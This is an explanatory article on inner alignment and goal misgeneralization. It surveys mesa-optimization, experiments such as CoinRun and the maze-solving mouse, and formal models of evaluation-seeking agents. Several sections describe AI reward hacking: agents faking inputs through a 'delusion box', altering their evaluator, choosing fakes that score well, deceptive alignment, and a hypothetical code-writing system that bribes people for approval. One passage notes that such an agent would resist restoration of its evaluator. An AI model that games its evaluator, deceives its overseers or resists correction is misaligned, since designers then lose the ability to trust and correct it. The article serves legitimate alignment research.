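# Inner alignment to a proxy evaluation: when an agent still pursues the outcome its designers intended

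## Intended outcome, outer objective and the agent's own goal

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial agents pursue what their builders intend. Within it, *inner alignment* is the match between the goal a trained agent has acquired and the objective its designers used to train it. The two may not match because designers choose a way of scoring behaviour and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the agent until its scores are high, rather than writing a goal into the agent directly. If the agent ends up with a goal, that goal is a by-product of this process.

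Three things can therefore differ. The *intended outcome* is what the designers want to happen in the world. The *outer objective* is the function or procedure that scores the agent in place of that outcome, since a training program usually cannot measure the outcome directly. The *agent's own goal* is what the finished agent pursues, which may match both, one or neither of the others.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) uses the example of an agent whose designers want it to make as many real diamonds as possible. The agent proposes plans, and an evaluator gives each plan a score meant to represent how many diamonds it would yield. The evaluator, which forum posts on the subject usually call a "grader", might be a formula, a person or another trained model. An agent that wants diamonds, one that wants high scores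 and one that wants glittering stones of any kind can all propose the same plans throughout training and earn the same scores.

### Where the definitions come from

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper first distinguishes the purpose for which a system was shaped from any goal that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. An optimizer, in the paper's sense, searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal algorithm and cannot be determined from its outward behaviour alone.

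Ordinary training involves one optimizer from the start: the learning algorithm, which they call the base optimizer. It is typically some form of gradient descent, a procedure that changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. Its criterion is the base objective, another name for the outer objective. If the resulting network also runs a search of its own, the network is a "mesa-optimizer" (*mesa* is their counterpart to *meta*, for the level below), and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective. On the simplifying assumption that the network finds the best policy by its own lights, the two relate as follows:

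$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations. The left-hand formula describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. The right-hand formula describes the agent, which picks the policy that does best on its own objective. The agent's objective affects training only through the agent's behaviour. Two agents with different goals but identical behaviour therefore get identical scores, and the scores alone give no basis for choosing between them.

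Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze where every door is red. The agent is rewarded for reaching a door, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go for either. It is robustly aligned with the base objective if it still heads for doors, and "pseudo-aligned" if it heads for red things, since its goal agreed with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

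More informative data does not always solve this. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay is evidence that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp on will both press the button as often as they can.

Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

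Inner alignment in this strict sense applies only to a network that contains a search process. For any system at all, one can ask instead what it appears to be optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective and equate it with whatever "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover (inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour). Hubinger later built a fuller set of definitions on this notion. The forum post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) restates them before proposing changes:

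| Term | Definition | For the diamond agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic | None of the plans it carries out does serious harm |
| Intent alignment | The best policy for the agent's behavioural objective would be impact aligned with humans | People could live with its complete success at what it appears to pursue |
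| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioural objective outside the training situations too | It stays competent in an unfamiliar factory |
| Outer alignment | Every model that performs optimally on the objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned | No agent could do perfectly by the evaluator's numbers and be after something harmful |
| Objective robustness | The best policy for the behavioural objective would be impact aligned with the base objective | What it appears to pursue still fits the evaluator's scoring in the unfamiliar factory |
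| Inner alignment | The best policy for the mesa-objective would be impact aligned with the base objective | The goal its internal search uses fits the evaluator's scoring |

By these definitions, inner alignment implies objective robustness, because a system that searches according to an objective should also behave as if it had that objective. Objective robustness and outer alignment together imply intent alignment, because the agent pursues what the evaluator scores, which is what people want. Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment, because the agent has acceptable aims and carries them out competently.

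None of these implications holds in reverse. An agent with no internal search can be objective robust although it has no mesa-objective to align. A weak agent with bad aims may do no harm because it lacks the ability. The most important case for the diamond agent is one in which two failures cancel. Suppose the evaluator also gives top scores to plans for making cut glass, but glass never comes up in training and the agent ends up wanting diamonds. The outer objective is bad, and the agent does poorly by the evaluator's scoring wherever glass is cheap, yet it wants exactly what its designers want. Outer and inner alignment together are enough to produce an agent with acceptable aims, but much of Turner's complaint is that people treat this as the only way to get one.

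### How firm the definitions are

The behavioural objective is a weak point because its definition relies on "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning. A participant in the discussion under *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* traced that phrase to a paper on reward modelling that introduces it without defining it. If the method assumes that the agent never errs, then every system is perfect at pursuing its own behavioural objective, even a bottle cap behaving like a bottle cap, and capability robustness can never fail. If the method allows for error, someone must decide which odd choices are mistakes and which reflect unusual preferences. "Performs well" is also vague. Suppose a well-meaning scientist unwittingly builds a machine that does terrible harm. The chain of implications entails that he lacked capability robustness, but it is hard to say in what sense.

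The same participant tried to repair the notion with an experiment that puts the agent in every possible environment and counts as its objective any reward function consistent with everything it does. A mathematical result gives this some support, but it covers only finite sets of states and actions and assumes that the agent acts optimally. He first thought the experiment would yield the mesa-objective. He later changed his mind because an agent can have a goal and act against it, as people who want to be happy often do. He then held that the experiment yields the behavioural objective, and that an agent has a mesa-objective only within some range of situations in which it pursues one thing coherently.

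The post itself more modestly proposes defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective. Outer and inner alignment would then combine directly into intent alignment, as most people already assume they do, and "intent" would refer to something in the agent instead of the pattern of its effects. However, this definition covers only agents that have a mesa-objective. One reply points out that if intention required an explicit search objective, humans could not act intentionally either, and asks for a notion that includes messy and partly competing internal drives.

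These disputes reflect two approaches to the whole problem. The *objective-focused* approach, to which Hubinger's definitions belong, is to find an objective that would be good to optimize in every situation and then produce an agent that pursues it. The *generalization-focused* approach, which the post associates with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, requires only that the objective reward the right behaviour in the situations that training contains, and that the agent then behave acceptably in others. The requirement on the objective is weaker because the score it would have given in a situation that never arose in training has no effect on the resulting network. Shah said in the discussion that he doubts real systems will contain mesa-objectives as people usually conceive them. His approach still relies on intent, however, since by "acceptable" he means that the system is trying to do what we want.

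*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the same subject into three kinds of objective, using terms from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what happens. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment. The paper attributes a goal to a system whenever the system's behaviour in some setting amounts to performing a task well, without requiring the system to represent the goal internally or "desire" it. A system can therefore have several goals at once, and different goals in different settings.

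This standard is convenient for experiments, but it cannot distinguish an agent that wants diamonds from one that wants high scores as long as the two act alike.

### Wanting diamonds and wanting the number

Distinguishing them requires an older pair of terms. An agent values something *terminally* when it wants it for its own sake, and *instrumentally* when it wants it as a means to something else. A diamond-maker who cares about diamonds values her furnace instrumentally and would give it up for a better one. The line need not be sharp. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* suggests, in a comment by its author, that a value is "more terminal" the more firmly an agent holds it fixed and adjusts its other values around it. Even on that view, it matters a great deal which of two things an agent holds fixed.

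Saying that the diamond agent is aligned with its outer objective can mean that it wants what the function is about, namely diamonds, or that it wants the function to return a high number. The first kind of agent is *outcome-valuing* and the second is *evaluation-seeking*. Suppose both agents find a plan that yields no diamonds but is worded so that the evaluator scores it above every other plan, and both understand this. Only the evaluation-seeking agent has a reason to choose it.

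The standard definitions are compatible with both of these readings, though some wordings suggest the number. Turner quotes a later formulation in which Hubinger describes inner alignment as the problem of arriving at a model that "optimizes for the loss/reward function it was trained on". Taken literally, this describes a model that pursues high values of that function.

Turner also quotes a podcast interview in which Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, ran into the same difficulty. Christiano described a strategy of first developing an objective that captures what humans want, then building a system that has internalized it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether this was an objective for the system to adopt or an objective over systems. Christiano conceded that "we're sort of equivocating". The objective begins as a ranking of systems by how well they behave, and the hope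 is that the system then adopts the same thing, "or some reflection of that thing".

A ranking of systems grades an agent's behaviour, whereas a goal specifies which states of the world the agent is to bring about. An agent therefore cannot adopt the ranking as its goal without translating it, and there are at least two ways to do so. The agent could want to rank high, or it could want the things that make agents rank high.

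Hubinger and colleagues come close to this point when they describe how a base objective can get into an agent. Training may change the agent's own objective until it matches the base objective, which they call internalization. Or the agent may learn about the base objective as a fact about the world, and its own objective may come to point at that fact. (An agent that learns the fact but only pretends to share the objective, for reasons of its own, is deceptively aligned.) They count both internalization and pointing as robust alignment because they judge alignment against the base objective. Neither guarantees an agent that wants diamonds. If the evaluator overrates glass, an agent that has internalized its scoring rule does too, and an agent that points at the evaluator's verdict follows its mistaken verdict.

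The ambiguity in the diamond example also appears in a scenario from Shah and colleagues, in which an AI system writes code changes that human programmers approve by clicking a "merge" button. Its makers want useful code, but the system has acquired the goal of getting people to click. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, so nobody can tell the two goals apart. As the system learns more about its own situation, it finds that it can instead steal money and bribe people to click, whatever the code contains. Shah and colleagues call the story implausible as written and offer it to illustrate a mechanism.

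### The designer as the first optimizer

One can try to simplify the scheme by starting the chain a step earlier, with the human designer. The designer wants L but finds it too laborious to pursue by hand, so she builds an agent and trains it on L. The agent ends up pursuing L′. If the agent then builds a helper and trains it on L′, the same relation repeats, and the helper will pursue some L″. In this picture, the designer is the base optimizer, her agent is the mesa-optimizer, and what Hubinger calls objective robustness is inner alignment between the two.

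Hubinger and colleagues instead think of the base optimizer as a plain algorithm, "not as an intelligent agent choosing to create a subagent", though they allow that some of their points would carry over. Their choice seems better for the diamond case, because the simplification hides a difference between the designer and gradient descent. The designer knows what her evaluator is for, so when she sees a pile of glass with a perfect score, she can tell that something has gone wrong and rewrite the evaluator. Gradient descent works only with the scores. The chain also begins with L already a loss function, which leaves out the step from diamonds to a number.

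### Training with an evaluator and wanting its output

An agent trained on an evaluator's scores does not necessarily come to want high scores. The learning algorithm uses the scores to change the agent's parameters. Turner compares loss functions to a chisel that carves patterns of thought into a network, and a chisel does not have to look like the statue. If designers reward an agent for putting away trash, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. Those computations may represent trash, tidiness, or the reward itself. The update rule does not by itself require the agent to have a concept of the evaluator or a desire to please it.

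Shah and colleagues report an experiment in which an agent was trained with reward but did not learn to pursue it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a simulated three-dimensional world. It gained reward for each correct visit, lost reward for each wrong one, and could observe the rewards it had received. During training it often had a partner that knew the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following competently, even as its reward fell well below what random movement would have earned. An auxiliary part of the training had taught the agent to predict its partner's position, which may have made following especially easy to learn. The experiment also involved a single agent of modest ability, so it cannot show how often training produces an agent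 that does pursue reward.

In some designs, the evaluator's output is the system's aim by construction. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a system that combines a model trained to predict the base objective with a powerful, hand-coded search procedure. The search looks for whatever the model rates highest, so there is no question about which goal training has instilled. Hubinger and colleagues see this as an advantage because training selects the model for accurate predictions, not for the behaviour those predictions lead to. But the training data don't settle what the model will predict in unfamiliar situations, where the search will still pick whatever the model rates highest.

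## What it means to share the designers' basis for decisions

A trained agent's behavior in an unfamiliar situation depends on what its choices respond to. Agents with different goals can behave identically in training, so the designers of the diamond agent need to know how it decides.

A participant in a 2022 forum debate about evaluators argued that an agent cares about whatever conditions its decisions ultimately depend on, and that the main task of alignment is to get an agent that makes "the right decisions for the right reasons". An agent's *decision basis* is the feature of the world, as the agent understands it, on which its choices depend. The agent shares its designers' basis if that feature is the one the designers care about. A diamond agent that values the outcome shares it, while one that seeks a high evaluation does not.

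The definition includes the words "as the agent understands it" because an agent can act only on what it believes. If an agent walks over a buried diamond without knowing it is there, we can't tell from this whether it wants diamonds.

### Changing one feature at a time

The definition suggests a way to test an agent when two features always occurred together in training. A researcher can change one feature, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

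This test can mislead in two ways. The agent may not notice the change, so its unchanged behaviour is uninformative. Or the feature may matter to the agent only as a means, as the furnace does to the diamond-maker, who will follow it across town if it moves. To find out whether the furnace matters to her only as a means, one has to make it useless and see whether she still goes to it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the test on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles,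 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Run to the end" is still ambiguous about the basis for the agent's decisions, since it might have been heading right or heading for the wall. To distinguish the two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it to the right each time, so it was not aiming for the wall.

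In Keys and Chests, another of their games, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display. Keys were only a means to reward, but the agent kept pursuing them when they could earn it nothing.

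Langosco and colleagues also tried to repair the CoinRun agent by placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, since such an agent would still sometimes bump into it. Even the agent trained without this variation missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may have slightly influenced its choices.

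### Later experiments

The CoinRun result is now several years old and comes from a small network trained from scratch on one game. It established that a correct reward function does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, but the 2 percent figure has turned out to be specific to that setting. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar grid worlds and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its proxy called for different behaviour. In one world, where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish, ordinary training produced the intended behaviour once about 1 percent of levels were of this kind. It took about 10 percent in a world where the cheese usually lay in the corner of a maze, and the same in a version of Keys and Chests.

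They also prove that rare exceptions may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the two goals differ in a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere falls short of the best possible average return by at most α, because it does perfectly well in all the other levels. If training can stop at any policy within ε of that best average, and α is no larger than ε, then it may stop at this agent's policy.

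Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. This shortfall is the agent's expected regret:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here V is the expected return of a policy π in a level θ. An adversary chooses levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a policy within ε of the best on this criterion is also within ε of optimal under any mixture of the available levels.

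Existing methods only approximate this. The most powerful method tested worked in all three worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was informative, but it was given the exact best return for each level, which designers would not usually know. When it had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, so the diamond designers would need an evaluator that is right in the cases where diamonds and their stand-ins diverge.

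Researchers can also look at how a policy decides instead of inferring it from behaviour alone. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which a person can read. In one case study, an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal, both of which stayed in the same place throughout training. The agent solved that level consistently but had not learned the general task. After retraining on levels with random positions, it solved those too, and the tree was still readable.

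### Failing in capability and failing in goal

An agent can do badly in a new situation because it is no longer competent or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. In conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference with CoinRun. If they change the image contrast, the agent can no longer play properly, which is a capability failure. If they move the coin, the agent plays well but goes to the wrong place, which is a goal failure. They consider goal failures potentially more dangerous because a capable agent can bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas incompetence causes only accidents.

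Langosco and colleagues propose a formal criterion as well. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes: that an agent was pursuing some reward function R, or that a "device" was following some fixed rule d without any goal. Each explanation averages over the possibilities, weighted by how plausible they are beforehand:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

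A policy has a goal failure if it earns low reward in the new environment and the agent explanation fits its paths better on average. In a 20-by-20 grid, paths that headed straight for the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers generated these paths by rule to check the definition, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in complex environments.

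Deception is a harder case. Suppose that an agent wants diamonds, and a dealer sells it cubic zirconia, a cheap lookalike. The agent bargained and paid competently but got no diamonds. Judged only by its behavior, it could pass for a successful collector of zirconia. But it bought the stones because it mistook them for diamonds, so its failure is one of capability. One way to check is to tell the agent that the stones are zirconia, without changing the stones. An agent that wants diamonds will stop buying them, whereas an agent that wants glittering stones has no reason to stop.

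To share the designers' basis for decisions, the agent must have a concept of diamonds and choose by it. It doesn't need perfect knowledge or immunity to deception. The designers don't need to supply a flawless procedure for recognizing diamonds, because an agent that wants diamonds has its own reason to get better at spotting fakes. Its mistakes can still do harm, because a dealer who can fool a competent agent can direct its abilities toward results that only the dealer wants.

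### Saying which feature the designers mean

The designers' own basis for decisions may be unclear even in a small maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This is a failure if the designers meant "line" rather than "yellow thing", but the training reward doesn't show which they meant.

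John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the difficulty goes much deeper when the goal is to give people what they value. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who has a causal model of the world, with variables X, and picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(X) \mid do(a)\right]$$

The person takes the expectation within their own model. Most of the variables in X are *latent*, meaning the person infers them rather than observing them. Our eyes register light, but we care about trees, cars and other people. We also care about how these things really are, not just about our estimates of them. For example, someone who wants her friends to be happy does not just want to believe that they are.

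A person's utility function takes its inputs from a model in her head, yet she wants something to be true outside her head. To help her, an AI system needs to know what in the world, or in its own model of the world, corresponds to those inputs. Sometimes nothing does. If she values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, no state of the world counts as giving her what she wants. A system that adopts her model will share its errors and predict badly, but a more accurate model may not contain the things she cares about.

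Wentworth does not think every concept is this troublesome. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tells you about others, so even an alien with a very different view of the world could recognize the pattern. Diamonds are probably similar, which is one reason they make a convenient example. "Human flourishing" is a harder case, since people disagree about what it includes and may be wrong about some of it.

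The problem also limits what one can learn by observing choices. A person may care about the happiness of strangers, but if nothing she does will ever affect them, her choices won't reveal that she cares. A test that changes one feature at a time can therefore miss part of what the designers value, even if they cooperate fully.

Whether an agent's model contains a given feature is partly an empirical question. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moved through a two-dimensional grid towards a goal. They found that the network contained a coarse map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and that the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. They conclude that researchers need to examine a model's internals as well as test its behaviour.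 But a goal square is far simpler to represent than most human concerns. An agent could also represent a feature without using it to choose, for example by tracking where the coin is but still running to the right.

### Whether an agent has one basis

A more basic doubt is whether a network's choices depend on any single feature. CoinRun gives some evidence that they may not. The agent has an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow, and the critic's estimates guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave much higher values to positions near the end of a level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when the end wall was permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through, and the actor kept going. In effect, the actor was moving right rather than heading for the wall,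 the position the critic rated highest.

Stronger evidence comes from a network that Langosco's group trained to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) placed the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and examined the square where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. The network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 percent of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time, so the choice was not just random. The straight-line distance to the cheese, one of the three, still mattered after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to it. Seeing cheese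 nearby apparently made the mouse more likely to go for it, even if walls made the route long.

The researchers then applied the one-feature test inside the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post, describes the usual procedure, which is to run the network on pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and compare its internal activations. Mini and colleagues identified 11 of the 128 channels in one layer as tracking the cheese. When they replaced those channels' activations with ones from another maze, the mouse's most likely move at the choice point changed in 40 percent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent if it was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the mouse to a chosen part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself was more effective, which suggests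 that other parts of the network also track it.

Neither the cheese nor the corner alone is the basis for this mouse's decisions. One view, associated with shard theory, is that an agent's values can be several influences rather than a single quantity that it maximizes everywhere. Each influence is active in some contexts and pushes towards certain actions, and the strongest combination determines what the agent does. People are arguably like this too. Someone may care about her health and her friends, and which of them determines how she spends her evening depends on whether a friend has called.

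If this reply is right, the test still works but has to become quantitative. Testers can offer the agent several things at once and move them around until going for one means a detour away from another. If the agent never makes a detour for something, it probably doesn't value that thing, and the length of any detour it does make gives some idea of how much it values it. Sharing the designers' basis then means that the feature they care about prevails wherever it conflicts with other influences and the outcome matters. This is more demanding than passing the test in one kind of situation, because an influence that has no effect in the tested situations may have one elsewhere.

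Several influences can still add up to fairly orderly preferences, as Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape. Twelve agents had one goal object, and the other 96 had a further stage of training with a second goal. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never met, and recorded which one it reached first. To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score s for each agent and predicted the choice between A and B by

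$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency. The scores usually reflected several features of an agent's goal objects, valued to different degrees, and shape tended to count for more than colour. But Langosco's agent preferred colour to shape, so there seems to be no general rule about which feature a network will pick up.

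Training history also affected the mixture. After the second stage of training, the agent still placed some value on a feature it had learned to value in the first, even if the second goal lacked that feature. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned much less about the new features of the second goal. By analogy, an agent that already likes glitter might earn high scores in diamond training by seeking glitter and develop only a weak interest in diamonds as such. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and all the agents used the same type of network on small mazes, so the analogy is only a hypothesis about larger systems.

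## Valuing an evaluation and valuing what it measures

An agent that wants high evaluations may want the evaluator to output a large number, or it may want plans that the evaluator's scoring rule rates highly, whether or not anyone runs the evaluator. An agent that wants diamonds may apply a fixed test for diamonds to the futures it predicts, or it may want the diamonds themselves and treat every test as fallible. These goals fail in different ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

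### Four agents and four plans

Let p be a plan and w the course the world takes if the agent carries it out. The notation do(p) means that the agent carries out p, and each expectation uses the agent's own beliefs.

The *signal-maximizer* wants the evaluator to emit as large a number r as possible:

$$p_{\text{signal}} = \arg\max_p \mathbb{E}\left[r \mid do(p)\right]$$

The *score-maximizer* treats the evaluator as a fixed function G that takes in a plan and returns a number. It wants the plan with the highest number:

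$$p_{\text{score}} = \arg\max_p G(p)$$

The *forecaster* predicts the outcome itself and rates it with the scoring function it has at the moment of choosing:

$$p_{\text{forecast}} = \arg\max_p \mathbb{E}\left[S_{\text{now}}(w) \mid do(p)\right]$$

The *outcome-valuing agent* wants real diamonds, and N(w) is how many of them there are:

$$p_{\text{outcome}} = \arg\max_p \mathbb{E}\left[N(w) \mid do(p)\right]$$

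All four agents now choose among four plans. Plan A is an ordinary manufacturing process. Plan B is a better process that the evaluator underrates. Plan C produces 120 convincing fakes, most of which the evaluator counts as diamonds. Plan D produces nothing, but it alters the evaluator so that it later outputs 1,000. We assume every agent knows all the numbers in the table.

| Plan | Real diamonds | Score from the evaluator as it now is | Number the evaluator later emits | Things that look like diamonds |
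|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 95 | 95 | 120 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The signal-maximizer picks D and the score-maximizer picks C. The outcome-valuing agent picks B, and so does the forecaster if its scoring function counts real diamonds. But if that function counts anything that looks like a diamond, the forecaster switches to C, which now earns 120 against 100 for B. The forecaster knows the fakes aren't diamonds, but its scoring function counts them the same as real ones.

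If the designers make the evaluator impossible to alter, plan D is no longer possible, but the signal-maximizer then chooses C rather than B. If A is the only one of the four plans anyone has thought of, all four agents make diamonds.

How far an agent's goal departs from its designers' therefore depends partly on what the agent is able to do. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, include this in their definition of misalignment. They take the designers' utility function u and the agent's utility function ũ, rescale both to have mean 0 and variance 1, and measure the expected gap between them:

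$$\text{misalignment} = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\,|u - \tilde{u}|\;\middle|\;do(\pi_1 = \pi)\right]$$

Here μ is the true environment and π is the agent's starting policy. The gap covers only the histories that this policy produces, so two functions that disagree about fakes can count as aligned if the agent never learns how to make fakes.

The formulas for the forecaster and the outcome-valuing agent have the same shape. Any agent needs some procedure for deciding what counts as a diamond, so in the choice among these four plans, the outcome-valuing agent is just a forecaster with a good scoring function. The two differ when an agent discovers that its procedure accepts fakes. The outcome-valuing agent will want to repair the procedure, but a forecaster whose function counts lookalikes has no reason to, because accepting them is not an error by that function.

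### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an abstract version of plan D in 2011. They place a device, the "delusion box", between an agent and the rest of its environment. Every observation passes through it, and the agent can reprogram it as part of its action:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent's program $d_t$ can alter it, and the agent sees the result, $o_t$. At first the program changes nothing. The box represents any shortcut a real-world agent might use to control its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

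Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would use the box. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments consistent with its experience. No real computer could run AIXI exactly. The reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. This makes it a signal-maximizer, and it programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step.

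It need not be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches once it is about 67 percent sure. If honest work brings 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91 percent sure.

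The goal-seeking agent wants to reach a definite goal, whose value halves with each step of delay. But its utility function identifies the goal only from the agent's observations, so this agent also uses the box to feed itself the observations that would indicate success. If the shortest convincing sequence takes m steps and reaching the goal honestly takes n, it switches at the latest when P exceeds 2^(m−n). With three steps to fake the goal and ten to reach it, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough. The agent uses the box even though it rates predicted futures with a fixed function of its own, which makes it more like a forecaster than a signal-maximizer.

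A prediction-seeking agent, which wants to predict its next input correctly, programs the box to output something simple and then predicts that. Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using the box. It wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it can't learn anything about what lies beyond the box from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already has full knowledge of the environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems.

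Unlike a human drug user, to whom Ring and Orseau compare it, the reinforcement-learning agent stays lucid, because it has to fake only its reward and can leave its other observations unaltered. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their whole view of the world.

This matters once the environment can change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the agent either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. With the box set to 1, the agent can lose reward only by losing its code, so the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. A signal-maximizer that has carried out plan D would likewise have no further use for diamonds, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone restoring the evaluator.

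### Rating the future by present standards

The forecaster avoids plan D because its formula uses its current scoring function. Plan D leads to a future in which the altered evaluator outputs 1,000, but the forecaster evaluates that future with its current function and finds no diamonds.

Several researchers have proposed versions of this idea. Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value" used the term "observation-utility maximization" for an agent that optimizes a function of its whole history of actions and observations. Citing Dewey, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside agents whose only goal is reward, since they may hijack their own reward function. It instead considers an agent whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs".

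*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) treats the problem formally, with two models of an agent that can rewrite itself. In both, each action has one part that affects the environment and another that changes the agent, by setting its next policy in one model and its next utility function in the other. The consequences are mostly similar, but certain pitfalls occur only when the agent can change its utility function. These could arise because an agent that cares how well its future utility function will be satisfied, whatever that function is, can adopt one that every outcome satisfies. An agent that can change only its policy still judges the results by its existing utility function.

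In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proves that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it evaluates each possible change to itself by its present utility function and makes the change only when that strictly increases the expected value. Such an agent will therefore not come to delude itself by changing its utility function. The result holds for any utility function, including a bad one, so a forecaster that counts diamond lookalikes is just as unwilling to change its utility function as one that counts diamonds.

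Protecting the function does not stop an agent from using the delusion box either, because the box changes the function's inputs. Ring and Orseau point out that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites its code only after proving the rewrite is useful, could still use the box.

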